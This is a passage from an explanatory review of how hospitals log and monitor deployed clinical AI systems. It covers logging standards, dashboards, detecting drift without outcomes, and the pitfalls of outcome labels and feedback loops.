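MedLog is a proposed standard for such records, modelled on syslog, the format computer networks have long used to report events. Noori and colleagues define nine fields: a header with times and identifiers, the model, the user, the target (usually a patient), inputs, internal artifacts such as retrieved documents, outputs, outcomes, and user feedback. Guardrail decisions have no field of their own, but a hospital could store them with the internal artifacts.

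Software builds a MedLog record from several messages. It sends the first when the model starts, so a record exists even if the model crashes before producing anything. This message contains the event number, model, user, patient and inputs. Later messages use the same event number to add the output, the feedback and the outcome, which can be added months later. The software that sends the messages can add records but can't read them.

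The team tried the format at four sites:

| Site | AI system | Patients | Records | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Warnings of organ failure in intensive care | 212 | 223,840 | 16.5% of alarms came in the first hour after admission |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Tetanus severity from a wearable sensor | 15 | 3,406 | Alerts stayed frequent while patients recovered |
| San Diego | Language model that fills in sepsis quality reports | 60 | 3,766 | Repeated answers to the same question agreed 95.4% of the time |
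| New York | Epic's prediction of missed appointments | 791,319 | 2,914,264 | Ranking of patients got worse in severe weather |

Staff in Bern had complained about alarms that came straight after admission, when a doctor is usually at the bedside anyway. The records confirmed the pattern, so the hospital stopped sending physicians the alarms raised in the first hour.

These pilots are good evidence that detailed records help analysts find problems in months of data. They are weaker evidence for live monitoring, because the researchers did not introduce known faults and measure how soon an alarm followed. None of the four systems was a scribe or an agent. The San Diego figure measures consistency rather than accuracy, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

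### VAMOS, a monitoring dashboard

MedLog specifies what to store, while Vanderbilt University Medical Center's VAMOS displays the results to the people who have to act on them. *Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system* (Salwei, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. The team held nine design sessions with clinicians, leaders and technical experts, built a working version, interviewed eight people about it and had specialists review it for usability problems. VAMOS has an overview of performance across the organisation, summaries that expand on request and a page for each model.

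This process tested whether people can understand and use the dashboard, not whether it detects faults. Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative* describes a demonstration on Vanderbilt's model for predicting readmissions, with limits for measures such as accuracy, drift, fairness and response to alerts. Peter Embi, who leads the work, called it a "1.0 version". Vanderbilt has since made the software open source. The health systems listed as collaborators, including UCSF, OHSU and Mass General Brigham, could eventually warn one another about faults in shared models. People using a dashboard still need to know what to do when a measure gets worse, and monitoring plans such as those in Stanford's *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (2025) are meant to specify this.

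### Closed products and silent updates

A hospital can keep useful records of a product without access to its code. The New York pilot logged a model that belongs to Epic. The health record system sends the model data about the patient and the appointment, and gets back a probability. A hospital that can copy both messages can check the predictions against actual attendance.

For a language model that runs on a vendor's servers, Noori and colleagues suggest a gateway, a program that receives every request to the model, records it and passes it on. But if the gateway stalls, the AI system stalls too. Getting a copy of the traffic from the vendor is safer, if the contract provides for one.

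Some scribes send the audio straight from a phone to the vendor. The hospital may then receive only the finished draft, which it can store alongside the signed note. Without the transcript, nobody can check whether the physician listened to the patient's chest. The hospital also lacks a record of the vendor's prompt and filter decisions. For a closed image reader, a hospital can at least use other models to judge how uncertain each result is. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) proposes this kind of ensemble monitoring.

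The version number is often the most serious omission. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) points out that hospitals may not know when a vendor has changed a language model. Suppose a scribe drafts 600 notes a day and a reviewer finds a new kind of error. If the records show that the version changed six days ago, the hospital has 3,600 notes to recheck. If it knows only that a review 30 days ago found no such errors, it has 18,000. It also can't tell whether an update caused the errors or something else did, such as a new clinic with noisier rooms starting to use the scribe.

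Contracts should therefore require a version number with every output and notice before every update. If the vendor refuses, the hospital can submit the same 20 invented consultations every night and compare the drafts. A sudden change suggests an update, but one changed answer is weak evidence because language models can respond differently to the same input. In San Diego, repeated answers about whether a patient had an infection agreed only 86% of the time. The hospital should first measure how much the drafts normally differ from night to night.

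Version tracking must also cover the software and codes around the model. Mayo's monitor wrongly showed a gradual fall in troponin tests, which detect heart damage. The laboratory had adopted a new code for troponin that the model didn't recognise. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem at an online shop, where a drop in visits by young customers could come from a marketing campaign, a competitor's sale or a broken data feed. The drift alert looks the same in all three cases. A dated list of changes to codes, equipment, order sets and software would often show the cause in minutes.

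### Privacy and retention

A complete record contains almost everything that makes a patient's chart sensitive, so it needs the same protection. Noori and colleagues recommend coded patient numbers, role-based access, a log of who reads the records and, where possible, references to data in the chart instead of copies. References leave less private data in the monitor, but if someone later corrects the chart, the reference leads to the corrected value and the value the model received is lost. A reference preserves the original value only if it points to a saved version that cannot change.

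Keeping the data inside the hospital makes compliance easier. A privacy assessment of PACS-AI under Quebec's health information law found no structural barrier, partly because the platform runs on the hospital's own computers and exports nothing. One of the platform paper's authors led the assessment, so this was not an outside review.

The records also show how staff work, such as how quickly a nurse opens alerts and how often a physician signs a draft unread. If managers use them to rank people, staff will learn to click "agree" and leave drafts open long enough to appear to have read them, and the monitor will lose its best evidence about human review. Routine reports should therefore show wards or professions rather than names, though on a ward with two night nurses, readers may still be able to tell who is who. A written rule, agreed with clinicians, should state who may look up a name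 and for what reason, such as investigating harm to a particular patient.

Each hospital can generate gigabytes to terabytes of records a day. Noori and colleagues suggest keeping full detail during trials and after major updates, sampling at other times, and keeping summaries for longer than details. The details must be kept at least until the label arrives. For example, Clalit Health Services in Israel uses a model that predicts hospital admission over the following year. If it deleted the inputs after 90 days, nobody could work out why a prediction had failed. Audio from consultations is more sensitive and rarely needs to be kept that long, but a hospital should review its sample of notes before deleting the recordings.

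### Recording faults

A monitor can raise false alarms or miss real ones because its records are wrong. The most deceptive fault is logging corrected inputs instead of the ones the model used. Suppose a patient's chart shows a normal lactate of 1.2 at 03:00, and the sepsis model gives a risk of 3%. At 03:40 the laboratory corrects the result to a dangerously high 4.2. If the monitor reads the chart the next midnight, it stores a lactate of 4.2 next to a risk of 3%. The model then appears to have given a low risk despite a high lactate, and the team may retrain a sound model when the problem is in the laboratory.

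The stored inputs may include a test result that came back after the system produced its score. A new model evaluated on those inputs will then have information that it would not have in practice, so it will look better than it is.

Another mistake is to record only the alerts. In the Ho Chi Minh City pilot, the system created a record only when the predicted probability passed 50%. Such records can be used to count false alerts but not the deteriorating patients the model missed, so sensitivity calculated from them alone would be 100%, however poor the model.

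| Fault | How it misleads the monitor |
|---|---|
| A missing value stored as a normal one | A broken laboratory feed looks like a ward full of healthy patients |
| Failed runs left out | The system seems reliable because only its successes count |
| Storage time used as event time | After a backlog, nurses seem to have acted before the alert |
| A repeated message stored twice | Alerts seem to increase whenever the network is slow |
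| An old score logged as new each time someone opens it | The model seems stable although it has stopped updating |
| Only high-risk cases stored | Slow changes in ordinary cases stay hidden |

PACS-AI records a reason whenever a model doesn't run, so failures aren't missing from its records. In about six weeks at the Montreal Heart Institute, 92 of 607 jobs failed, all because the study contained no suitable images of the heart's arteries. If the system had recorded only the 515 successes, nobody could have told whether the other 92 jobs had failed for a harmless reason or because of a fault. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) recommends synchronising clocks across all the logs to address timing errors.

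A replay can reveal several of these faults at once. Each week, the hospital runs the inputs from a few hundred stored records through the stored version of the risk model and compares the results with the stored scores, which should match exactly. In the lactate example, the replay would give a much higher risk than 3%, which shows that the stored inputs are not the ones the model received. Replays don't work as well for language models, whose answers vary, and they may be impossible for closed products. In those cases, staff can compare a few records each week with what was on the clinician's screen at the time.

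## Detecting drift before outcomes are known

A label-free signal is a measurement that a monitor can take while an AI system runs, before anyone knows what happened to the patient. Labels can take months to arrive, so these signals are often the only early evidence of drift. They range from a count of missing laboratory results, which takes a database query, to a method that needs five extra models and thousands of labelled scans. None of them measures accuracy directly, so a hospital needs to know how closely each signal follows accuracy and which faults don't change the signal.

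### Missing and late inputs

The easiest signal to collect is how often expected inputs are missing when the system produces an output. A monitor should calculate this rate separately for each input. Suppose a sepsis model uses 30 inputs and lactate is normally missing for 20% of patients. If the lactate feed fails, that rate jumps to 100%, but the average across all 30 inputs rises by less than three percentage points.

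A lactate result can be missing because nobody ordered the test or because the laboratory hasn't finished it. A rise in missing results suggests a change in patients or clinical habits if clinicians are ordering the test less often, and a laboratory delay if more tests are unfinished. A monitor can distinguish these causes only if the record includes orders as well as results.

Late data are harder to notice because the patient's chart eventually looks complete. Suppose nurses on one ward start entering vital signs at the end of the shift instead of at the bedside. By morning no values are missing, but overnight the model was using measurements up to eight hours old. Old inputs can change a score considerably, as the records of Bern's BEACON model showed. The monitor should track how old each input is when the model computes a score. It should report the age of the oldest 5% as well as the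 average, because a few very late results may barely change the average.

### Four deployed systems over 18 to 24 months

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on these simple signals. The study followed four AI systems in routine use at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months and covered about 1.8 million predictions. System A predicted transfers to intensive care within 24 hours, and System B predicted sepsis. System C supported diagnosis in specialist outpatient clinics, mainly from laboratory results. System D used measurements from CT and MR scans to predict adverse outcomes within 30 days. The models, their inputs and their alert thresholds stayed the same throughout.

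The table shows each measure before deployment, in the first six months of use and in the period after that.

| System | AUROC | Calibration slope (ideal 1) | Calibration intercept (ideal 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, deterioration | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 0.02, −0.18, −0.36 |
| B, sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 0.01, −0.21, −0.41 |
| C, diagnosis | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | −0.01, −0.09, −0.17 |
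| D, imaging | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 0.00, −0.08, −0.19 |

In Systems A and B, calibration clearly failed first. Their AUROC fell by only 0.01 in the first six months, which a hospital would probably dismiss as noise, but their calibration slopes fell by 0.13, meaning the predictions had become too extreme. If System A's later slope and intercept describe a single fitted line, patients given a score of 80% had a real risk of about 65%, and those given 5% had a real risk of about 8%.

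System D is an exception. Its AUROC dropped by 0.03 in the first six months and by 0.07 in total, the largest drop of the four systems. Its early calibration slope was 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.02), still compatible with perfect calibration. A monitor that tracked only the slope would have been slow to detect the drop in AUROC.

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) offers some support for the more common pattern. It cites a study of seven models for acute kidney injury over nine years. The models continued to rank patients about as well as before, but their calibration got worse.

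Kopanitsa then examined which signals were associated with a falling calibration slope. In the next table, a more negative number means a stronger association between the signal and worse calibration. An asterisk marks results whose 95% confidence interval includes zero.

| Signal | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Late data | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.08* | −0.23 |
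| Change in which inputs were available | −0.22 | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Change in how common the outcome was | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.07* | −0.08* |
| Change in patient demographics | −0.05* | −0.04* | −0.03* | −0.06* |

Missing inputs had a stronger association than demographics in all four systems, and late data did in three, with only a small difference in System C. In Systems A and B, the inputs that went missing more often were mainly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and nursing documentation. These depend on how quickly staff and laboratories work, so the likely problem was a change in workflow. The result also held when Kopanitsa left out each system in turn, with data and workflow signals explaining an additional 21–28% of the variation in calibration slope, compared with 5–7% for patient population signals.

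These are associations from a retrospective study at one organisation, so they don't show that missing data caused the miscalibration. An overcrowded ward, for example, could both delay laboratory results and change which patients go to intensive care. The weak association with demographics also doesn't show that a change in patients is harmless, because age and sex may have varied little there over two years. The difference in patients was far bigger for the rheumatoid arthritis model that did much worse at a safety-net hospital.

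The study also didn't test an alarm. Missingness and delays changed before or at the same time as calibration, but the paper reports no typical lead time or false-alarm rate. The results are a good reason to collect these signals, which takes few resources, but not to assume they will give weeks of warning.

### The population stability index

A missing share is a single number, but most inputs have a whole distribution of values. The population stability index (PSI) measures how much a distribution has changed. The monitor sorts the values into bins, calculates the share of patients in each bin during a reference period and again now, and adds up

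(new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

over all the bins, where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose the share of patients with no lactate result rises from 20% to 35%. With one bin for "missing" and one for "present", the calculation is:

- Missing: (0.35 − 0.20) × ln(0.35 ÷ 0.20) = 0.15 × 0.560 = 0.084
- Present: (0.65 − 0.80) × ln(0.65 ÷ 0.80) = −0.15 × −0.208 = 0.031

The PSI is therefore about 0.115. To detect changes in the lactate values as well, the monitor would split "present" into several bins, such as below 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 4 and above 4.

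By convention, a PSI below 0.1 counts as little change, 0.1 to 0.25 as moderate and more than 0.25 as large, so the lactate change counts as moderate. These cut-offs come from credit scoring, where banks use the PSI to check whether new applicants resemble earlier ones. They are convenient for deciding which inputs to look at first, but they have no special meaning in medicine.

PSI cutoffs don't measure statistical significance. In a group of 20 patients, a rise in missing results from 20% to 35% means seven instead of four, and chance alone would produce seven or more about 9% of the time. Among 2,000 patients, chance could not plausibly explain the same rise, yet the PSI is 0.115 in both cases. Using more bins makes the problem worse. When the reference period is long, the average PSI from chance alone is roughly the number of bins minus one, divided by the number of new patients. With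 ten equally filled bins and 50 patients a week, that is 0.18, so a stable input would usually appear to have changed.

The size of a PSI can also mislead. If the missing share rises from 1% to 6%, the PSI is only 0.09, which counts as little change even though six times as many patients lack the result. The PSI is also the same in either direction, so repairing a laboratory feed (missing share down from 35% to 20%) gives the same 0.115 as breaking it (up from 20% to 35%). Nor does it reflect how much the model relies on the input. A PSI of 0.3 for an input the model barely uses may matter less than a PSI of 0.05 for lactate.

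### Other distances between distributions

Guan and colleagues describe drift tests in general as checking whether δ(P_ref, P_cur) > ε, where P_ref is the distribution in the reference period, P_cur is the current distribution, δ measures the distance between them and ε is the cut-off. The PSI is one possible δ. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) lists others. The review reports the consensus of an expert group that the British medicines regulator convened.

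The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It suits numerical values and doesn't require sorting them into bins. For example, if 60% of lactate results used to be 1.5 or lower and 45% are now, the statistic is 0.15, provided the gap is no wider at any other value. The table shows four other measures of the change in missing lactate results.

| Measure | How it works | Result |
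|---|---|---|
| PSI | Adds the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions | 0.115 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | Compares the new distribution with the old, in one direction only | 0.061 |
| Hellinger distance | Compares the square roots of the shares, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.120 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | Compares each distribution with the average of the two | 0.014 |

The same change is above a cut-off of 0.1 on two of these measures and far below it on the other two, so a hospital can't use one measure's cut-off for another.

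*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows that a fixed cut-off can produce false alerts. The simulated mental-health model had 22 inputs, and the monitor raised an alert when any input's Jensen–Shannon divergence exceeded 0.1. With so many inputs, random variation alone could trigger alerts, and some came before any drift had begun. When the model's positive predictive value later fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, none of the label-free monitors gave a reliable signal.

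The reference period matters as much as the measure. A monitor that compares each month with the month before can miss a slow change that adds up over two years. One that compares every month with last July will raise an alarm each winter when influenza arrives. Using the same season of an earlier year as the reference avoids both problems, provided the model performed well then.

### Changes in the outputs

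The distribution of a model's scores is often more useful to monitor than the distribution of any one input, because the scores reflect each input according to how much the model relies on it. The fault that halved the scores of the ten invented patients would lower the average score from 30% to 15% on the same day. The hospital would still need outcomes to tell whether the new scores were wrong or the patients were healthier, but a sudden halving is a good reason to check the software first.

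*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on records from 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The model predicted whether an inpatient would die within two weeks. The monitor compared the model's predictions across periods and groups using maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical test that can detect changes in a distribution's shape as well as its average. The researchers chose this combination because it worked best on artificial drift.

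At one hospital, the monitor detected drift when the number of BNP tests changed and again when the number of D-dimer tests changed. Doctors use BNP to look for heart failure and D-dimer to look for blood clots. Both changes came with worse predictions for some patients, including a 0.12 fall in AUROC for those with respiratory disease. But the monitor detected no drift when two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test.

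The length of the comparison window also affected whether the monitor detected drift. With 14-day windows, it detected drift in April 2020. It found none when it compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data, because averaging over the longer period hid the first wave.

Combining hospitals can hide drift in the same way. Suppose ten equally busy hospitals share an image reader that flags 10% of scans. If a new scanner at one hospital doubles that hospital's rate to 20%, the overall rate rises only to 11%. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) simulated a network of imaging centres and found that separate monitors for each centre detected drift better than a single pooled one, improving the F1 score by 1.4–10.3%. The F1 score combines the share of real drift that a monitor detects with the share of its alarms that are correct. However, each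 separate monitor has fewer cases, so random variation is greater.

### Image features

Monitors for image-reading AI use a second neural network to condense each image into a short list of numbers, called features, and compare the distributions of those features. Comparing the millions of pixels in an image one by one would reveal little.

The first well-known system of this kind was built for chest X-rays by Soin, Merkow and colleagues (2022), in *CheXstray*. It combined three sources: information stored with the image, such as the patient's age and the type of view; features from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them; and the image reader's own scores. For each measure, the monitor calculated

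weight × (current value − usual value) ÷ usual spread

and added up the results to get a single score.

The team tested the score by deliberately creating drift in public X-rays from a Spanish hospital. They replaced ordinary images with ones that were difficult for the model, mixed side views into a stream of front views, and added X-rays of children. The combined score tracked the model's AUROC well. But the team had set the weights partly with difficult images selected in much the same way, which made the first test easier than real use would be. They also assumed that the relation between images and diagnoses stayed fixed.

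*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) uses 239,235 chest X-rays taken at three hospital sites in Ontario before and after Covid-19 arrived. The detector, which combined autoencoder features with the model's outputs, flagged the first wave after a delay, but the model's average AUROC over 14 findings hardly changed.

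Kore and colleagues also found that detection depended heavily on the number of images. When they increased the proportion of male patients, samples of 500 images never gave a clear signal, and samples of 4,000 gave one only with a 40% increase. A hospital that takes 100 chest X-rays a day would need 40 days to collect 4,000. The type of change mattered too. The method detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but required a 30% increase in patients over 65, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference.

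A monitor needs fewer images to detect a bigger change. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* describes simulations of 60 days with 100 images a day, in which the monitor detected a switch from adults' X-rays to children's and from one public image collection to another. A hospital with moderate volume can therefore hope to detect a misdirected stream of images, but probably not a gradual change in its patients.

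CheXstray's successor, MMC+, uses a general-purpose medical image model to produce the features, so hospitals don't have to train their own autoencoder. Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues tested it on all 90,581 chest X-ray studies that Massachusetts General Hospital performed from July 2019 to June 2021 (*Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, 2024). They used data from late 2019 to set a cut-off of 10 for the drift score. The score began to climb in mid-March 2020, passed the cut-off in early April and stayed above it until the end of the study. Part of the delay came from the 30-day windows, which at first contained many X-rays from before the pandemic.

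A drift score cut-off of 10 separated stable from unstable performance for some findings. The researchers considered a finding's AUROC normal if it was within three standard deviations of its average in late 2019. For an enlarged heart, AUROC was normal in 71% of the 30-day windows with a drift score below 10, but in only 5% of those with a higher score. For a collapsed lung, it was always normal. For lung opacity, the share dropped from 83% to 10%, but the model had become better at finding it. A high drift score therefore means that performance has become less predictable, but not necessarily worse.

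This test is more realistic than the simulations, but it includes only one major drift event. The windows also overlap by up to 29 days, so hundreds of them amount to far fewer independent tests. A score that stays above its cut-off for more than a year can't signal a second problem. Once a hospital has checked the model under the new conditions, it needs to set a new reference period.

### Disagreement with other models

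A hospital can also run other models on the same case and see whether they agree. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) introduces the ensembled monitoring model, which does this for commercial products that look for brain bleeds on CT scans. The monitoring model needs only the scan and the product's final answer, so it works without access to the vendor's code.

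The monitor consists of five neural networks with different designs, which the Stanford team trained on 18,370 labelled head scans from a public collection. Each network independently classifies a scan as showing a haemorrhage or not, and the monitor reports how many of the five agree with the product. The team tested the monitor with an FDA-cleared product on 2,919 scans from their own institution.

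| | All five networks agreed with the product | At least one disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Product right | 1,479 scans (50.7%) | 848 scans (29.1%) |
| Product wrong | 138 scans (4.7%) | 454 scans (15.6%) |

The product was wrong on 35% of the scans where at least one network disagreed with it, and on 9% of those where all five agreed. The 138 errors shared by all five networks are worrying, because a radiologist who sees complete agreement may look less carefully. The paper's counts imply that the product missed 532 of the 1,315 haemorrhages in the test set, and that all five networks also missed 117 of them. These were mostly very small or faint bleeds.

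The team then chose rules for flagging doubtful results. If the product reported a haemorrhage, the monitor flagged the scan when no more than two networks agreed. If the product reported none, the monitor flagged it only when all five disagreed. The benefit depended on how common haemorrhages were:

| Share of patients with a haemorrhage | Product reports a haemorrhage: accuracy gain / false alarms | Product reports none: accuracy gain / false alarms |
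|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% / 0.89% | 3.4% / 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% / 0.45% | 1.4% / 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% / 0.14% | 0.41% / 1.4% |

The gains are relative to the product's accuracy without the monitor. They are best-case figures because they assume that a radiologist who rereads a flagged scan is always right. Checking positive results is worthwhile at every level, but when haemorrhages are rare, checking negative results mostly produces unnecessary rereading because nearly all of them are already correct.

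Fang and colleagues suggest tracking agreement over time to detect drift, but they haven't tested this. In their data, all five networks agreed with the product on 55% of scans. With 100 scans a week, that share would vary between about 45% and 65% by chance, so only a large change would stand out within a week. The share also depends on how many patients have a haemorrhage. If a new scanner causes the product and the five networks to make the same errors, agreement may not fall at all.

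The method takes much more work than counting missing inputs. A hospital needs a labelled training set for each task. Stanford HAI reports that the monitor's performance differed by patients' gender, age and race. The networks can also become outdated, so someone has to monitor them too.

### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

If a model's probabilities are right, a hospital can use them to estimate the model's accuracy without knowing any outcomes. When the sepsis model alerts for a patient with a predicted risk of 80%, the alert has an 80% chance of being right. When it doesn't alert for a patient with a predicted risk of 10%, that decision has a 90% chance of being right. Averaging these chances over the ten invented patients gives an estimated accuracy of 76%. The actual accuracy is 70%, which is reasonably close for such a small group.

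After the fault halves every score, the model misses two sepsis cases instead of one, yet estimated accuracy rises to 83%. True accuracy also rises, to 80%, because there are two fewer false alerts. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure when missed cases matter most. Estimating missed cases directly is better in principle, but the method's estimate is 1.1 instead of 2, because halving the scores also halves the expected number of sepsis cases.

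Modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, meaning their average confidence exceeds their accuracy. The usual remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw outputs by a constant, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. Engineers choose the temperature so that average confidence matches measured accuracy on labelled validation data. A model that is 90% confident but right 80% of the time needs a temperature above 1, which makes its probabilities less extreme.

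A single temperature doesn't work well when one class is much rarer than another, because models are often overconfident about the common class and underconfident about the rare one. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) describes MOVAL, a tool that uses a separate correction for each class and combines several measures of confidence. It can also estimate sensitivity, positive predictive value and AUROC. In 6,572 test settings across six tasks, MOVAL reduced estimation error by 43% for real-world classification and by more than half for outlining structures in images.

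However, the corrections come from old labelled data, and the estimates are accurate only if the calibration still holds. In Kopanitsa's study, calibration failed before anything else in Systems A and B. By the later period, the confidence method would have predicted that 80 out of 100 System A patients with a score of 80% would go to intensive care, while the fitted line implies about 65. The performance estimate would therefore have been too optimistic when the hospital needed a warning.

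Li and colleagues designed MOVAL mainly for changes in how images are taken, where the corrections may hold up better. For a risk score in a busy hospital, a confidence-based estimate is most useful in the weeks between checks against real outcomes, but it shouldn't replace them.

### Harmless and harmful drift

An average AUROC over many findings can hide a problem with one of them. In Kore and colleagues' data, the X-rays changed during the first wave of Covid-19 but the average over 14 findings did not, so the drift seemed harmless. In other experiments, though, they found that results for single findings were more sensitive than the average. At Massachusetts General, Merkow and colleagues reported each finding separately and saw a lasting drop for enlarged hearts during the pandemic. A hospital should check the individual diagnoses that matter most before calling drift harmless.

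In a breast-screening study cited by Rotalinti and colleagues, a routine software update to the mammography equipment caused harmful drift by slightly changing the brightness of the images. The AI model stayed the same, but its recall rate, the share of women it would call back for more tests, tripled. A monitor of image features could have detected the change in brightness, and a daily count of recalls would have revealed the increase.

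The size of a change in the data doesn't show whether it will harm a model's performance. A pandemic greatly changed the patient population in Ontario with little effect on average performance, while a software update that radiologists might not notice made a screening model unusable at its existing threshold.

A hospital can sometimes estimate how much drift harms a model's performance by imitating the drift on older cases with known outcomes. If missing lactate results have risen from 20% to 35%, the team can take last quarter's records, delete lactate results until 35% are missing, and run the model again. If sensitivity and calibration barely change, the drift is probably harmless. The test is rough because results don't go missing at random. Most of the missing results may come from the busiest ward, for example, so the team should delete results from the wards and hours where the losses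 occurred.

Only patients' outcomes can reveal pure concept drift, in which the same inputs come to carry a different risk. The label-free signals described here all depend only on the inputs. If a new strain of bacteria makes sepsis twice as likely in patients with the same temperature, heart rate and laboratory values, the share of missing values, the PSI, the scores, the agreement between models and the estimated accuracy all stay the same.

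## Measuring performance once outcomes arrive

Labels are the only direct evidence of whether an AI system's outputs are right. Kopanitsa's study, for example, detected falling calibration slopes only by comparing predictions with patients' outcomes. But labels arrive late and contain errors, and a system that prompts treatment also changes the outcomes used as its labels.

### Where labels come from

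| Source | Typical wait | Common errors |
|---|---|---|
| Event in the record, such as transfer to intensive care | Hours to days | Depends on free beds as well as on illness |
| Laboratory result, such as a blood culture | Days | Contaminated samples; no result for patients nobody tested |
| Radiology report | Minutes to weeks | Vague wording; missed findings; the radiologist saw the AI result |
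| Billing code | Weeks | Coding rules change; codes describe imaging findings poorly |
| Later diagnosis, such as lung cancer | Months | Patients move away or never have the decisive test |
| Expert review | As long as the experts take | Experts are expensive and disagree |

Some outcomes take months to confirm because the model predicts that far ahead. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* gives the example of a model that predicts death within six months, so nobody can fully check January's predictions until July. Backlogs can also delay the results needed to check a prediction. In the UK, an estimated 330,000 X-rays were waiting more than 30 days for a report, according to Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*.

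Even laboratory results can be wrong as outcome labels. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* describes a hospital that tracked a blood-culture prediction tool for a year and found that its AUROC stayed steady, averaging 0.78. The positivity rate was 13.4% and the contamination rate 10.3%, so a monitor that counted any bacterial growth as infection would have had many wrong labels.

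Definitions change too. In 2016, international guidelines stopped defining sepsis by signs of inflammation and started defining it by organ failure. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained on the old definition perform erratically against the new one. A hospital that changes its definition should relabel its older cases, or the monitor may raise a false alarm, as with the new billing codes for sepsis.

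Some patients never get a label because the AI system influences who has the decisive test. If the system flags a lung nodule on a scan, the patient may have a biopsy, but a patient whose nodule it misses may go home and count as healthy for years. Statisticians call this verification bias, and it makes sensitivity look too high.

### Radiology reports as labels

For AI that reads medical images, the radiologist's report is the most convenient source of labels, and a language model can label thousands of reports yes or no. Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025) did this for a commercial brain-bleed detector in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, using 29,766 head scans from 14 hospitals. Nine language models read the conclusion of each report. Two radiologists then reviewed 1,726 reports, mostly those where the detector and the language models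 disagreed, and found that 14% of these were too vague or incomplete to show whether there was a bleed.

The detector's score depended on which language model supplied the labels. It was 0.52 with labels from GPT-4o alone and 0.57 with labels from a majority of the nine models, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A hospital that switched labeling models mid-year could mistake the resulting change in score for a change in the detector. The models also made systematic mistakes, such as counting scalp bruises as bleeding inside the skull.

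A more basic problem is that the radiologists had seen the detector's results before they wrote their reports. If the detector missed a faint bleed, the radiologist might look less carefully and miss it too, and the report would then make the detector's error look like a correct negative.

Reports also contain human errors, though estimates of how many vary widely. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, software compared 25,104 chest X-rays with their signed reports and found 5,289 discrepancies. An outside radiologist considered 47 of them clinically relevant misses, and the hospitals' own radiologists agreed on 35, or 0.1% of all X-rays. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* covers a study in which an AI system detected 99.1% of abnormal X-rays, far more than the reports did. Much of the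 gap is probably because the first study counted only important findings that the software had noticed, while the second counted abnormal X-rays of any kind.

Newer language models can help clean up old labels. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026) compared a model's reading of 24,434 chest CT reports with the labels in a public dataset. The two agreed 96.4% of the time, and a radiologist who reviewed 97 of the disagreements sided with the model in 72. This suggests that monitoring teams should have experts review the cases where the label and the AI system disagree, plus a small random sample of those where they agree, since errors shared by both would otherwise go unnoticed.

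### When an AI system changes its own labels

A sepsis alert is meant to prevent the outcome it predicts. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Staff treat all 100, and treatment prevents deterioration in 20 of the 40. The observed positive predictive value is then 20%, although the model was right about 40% of the patients it flagged.

Measured sensitivity also falls. If another 10 patients deteriorate without an alert, the model appears to have caught 20 of 30 cases, or 67%, when it actually caught 40 of 50, or 80%.

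The better treatment prevents the outcome a model predicts, the less accurate the model appears. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, observed sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and positive predictive value by about 65%, although the model had not changed. A hospital relying on those figures might retrain or switch off a model that was saving lives.

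Feedback can also make a harmful model look good. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) imagine a model used to decide who may receive ECMO, a machine that does the work of failing lungs. Patients need a predicted survival of at least 10%. The model predicts 9% for people who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO, and they die. After being retrained on those deaths, the model predicts 0% for the next such patient. Its predictions come true even if ECMO could have saved some of these patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows mathematically that a model can keep its accuracy after installation while its use harms patients, and that a fall in its ability to rank patients can be a sign of benefit.

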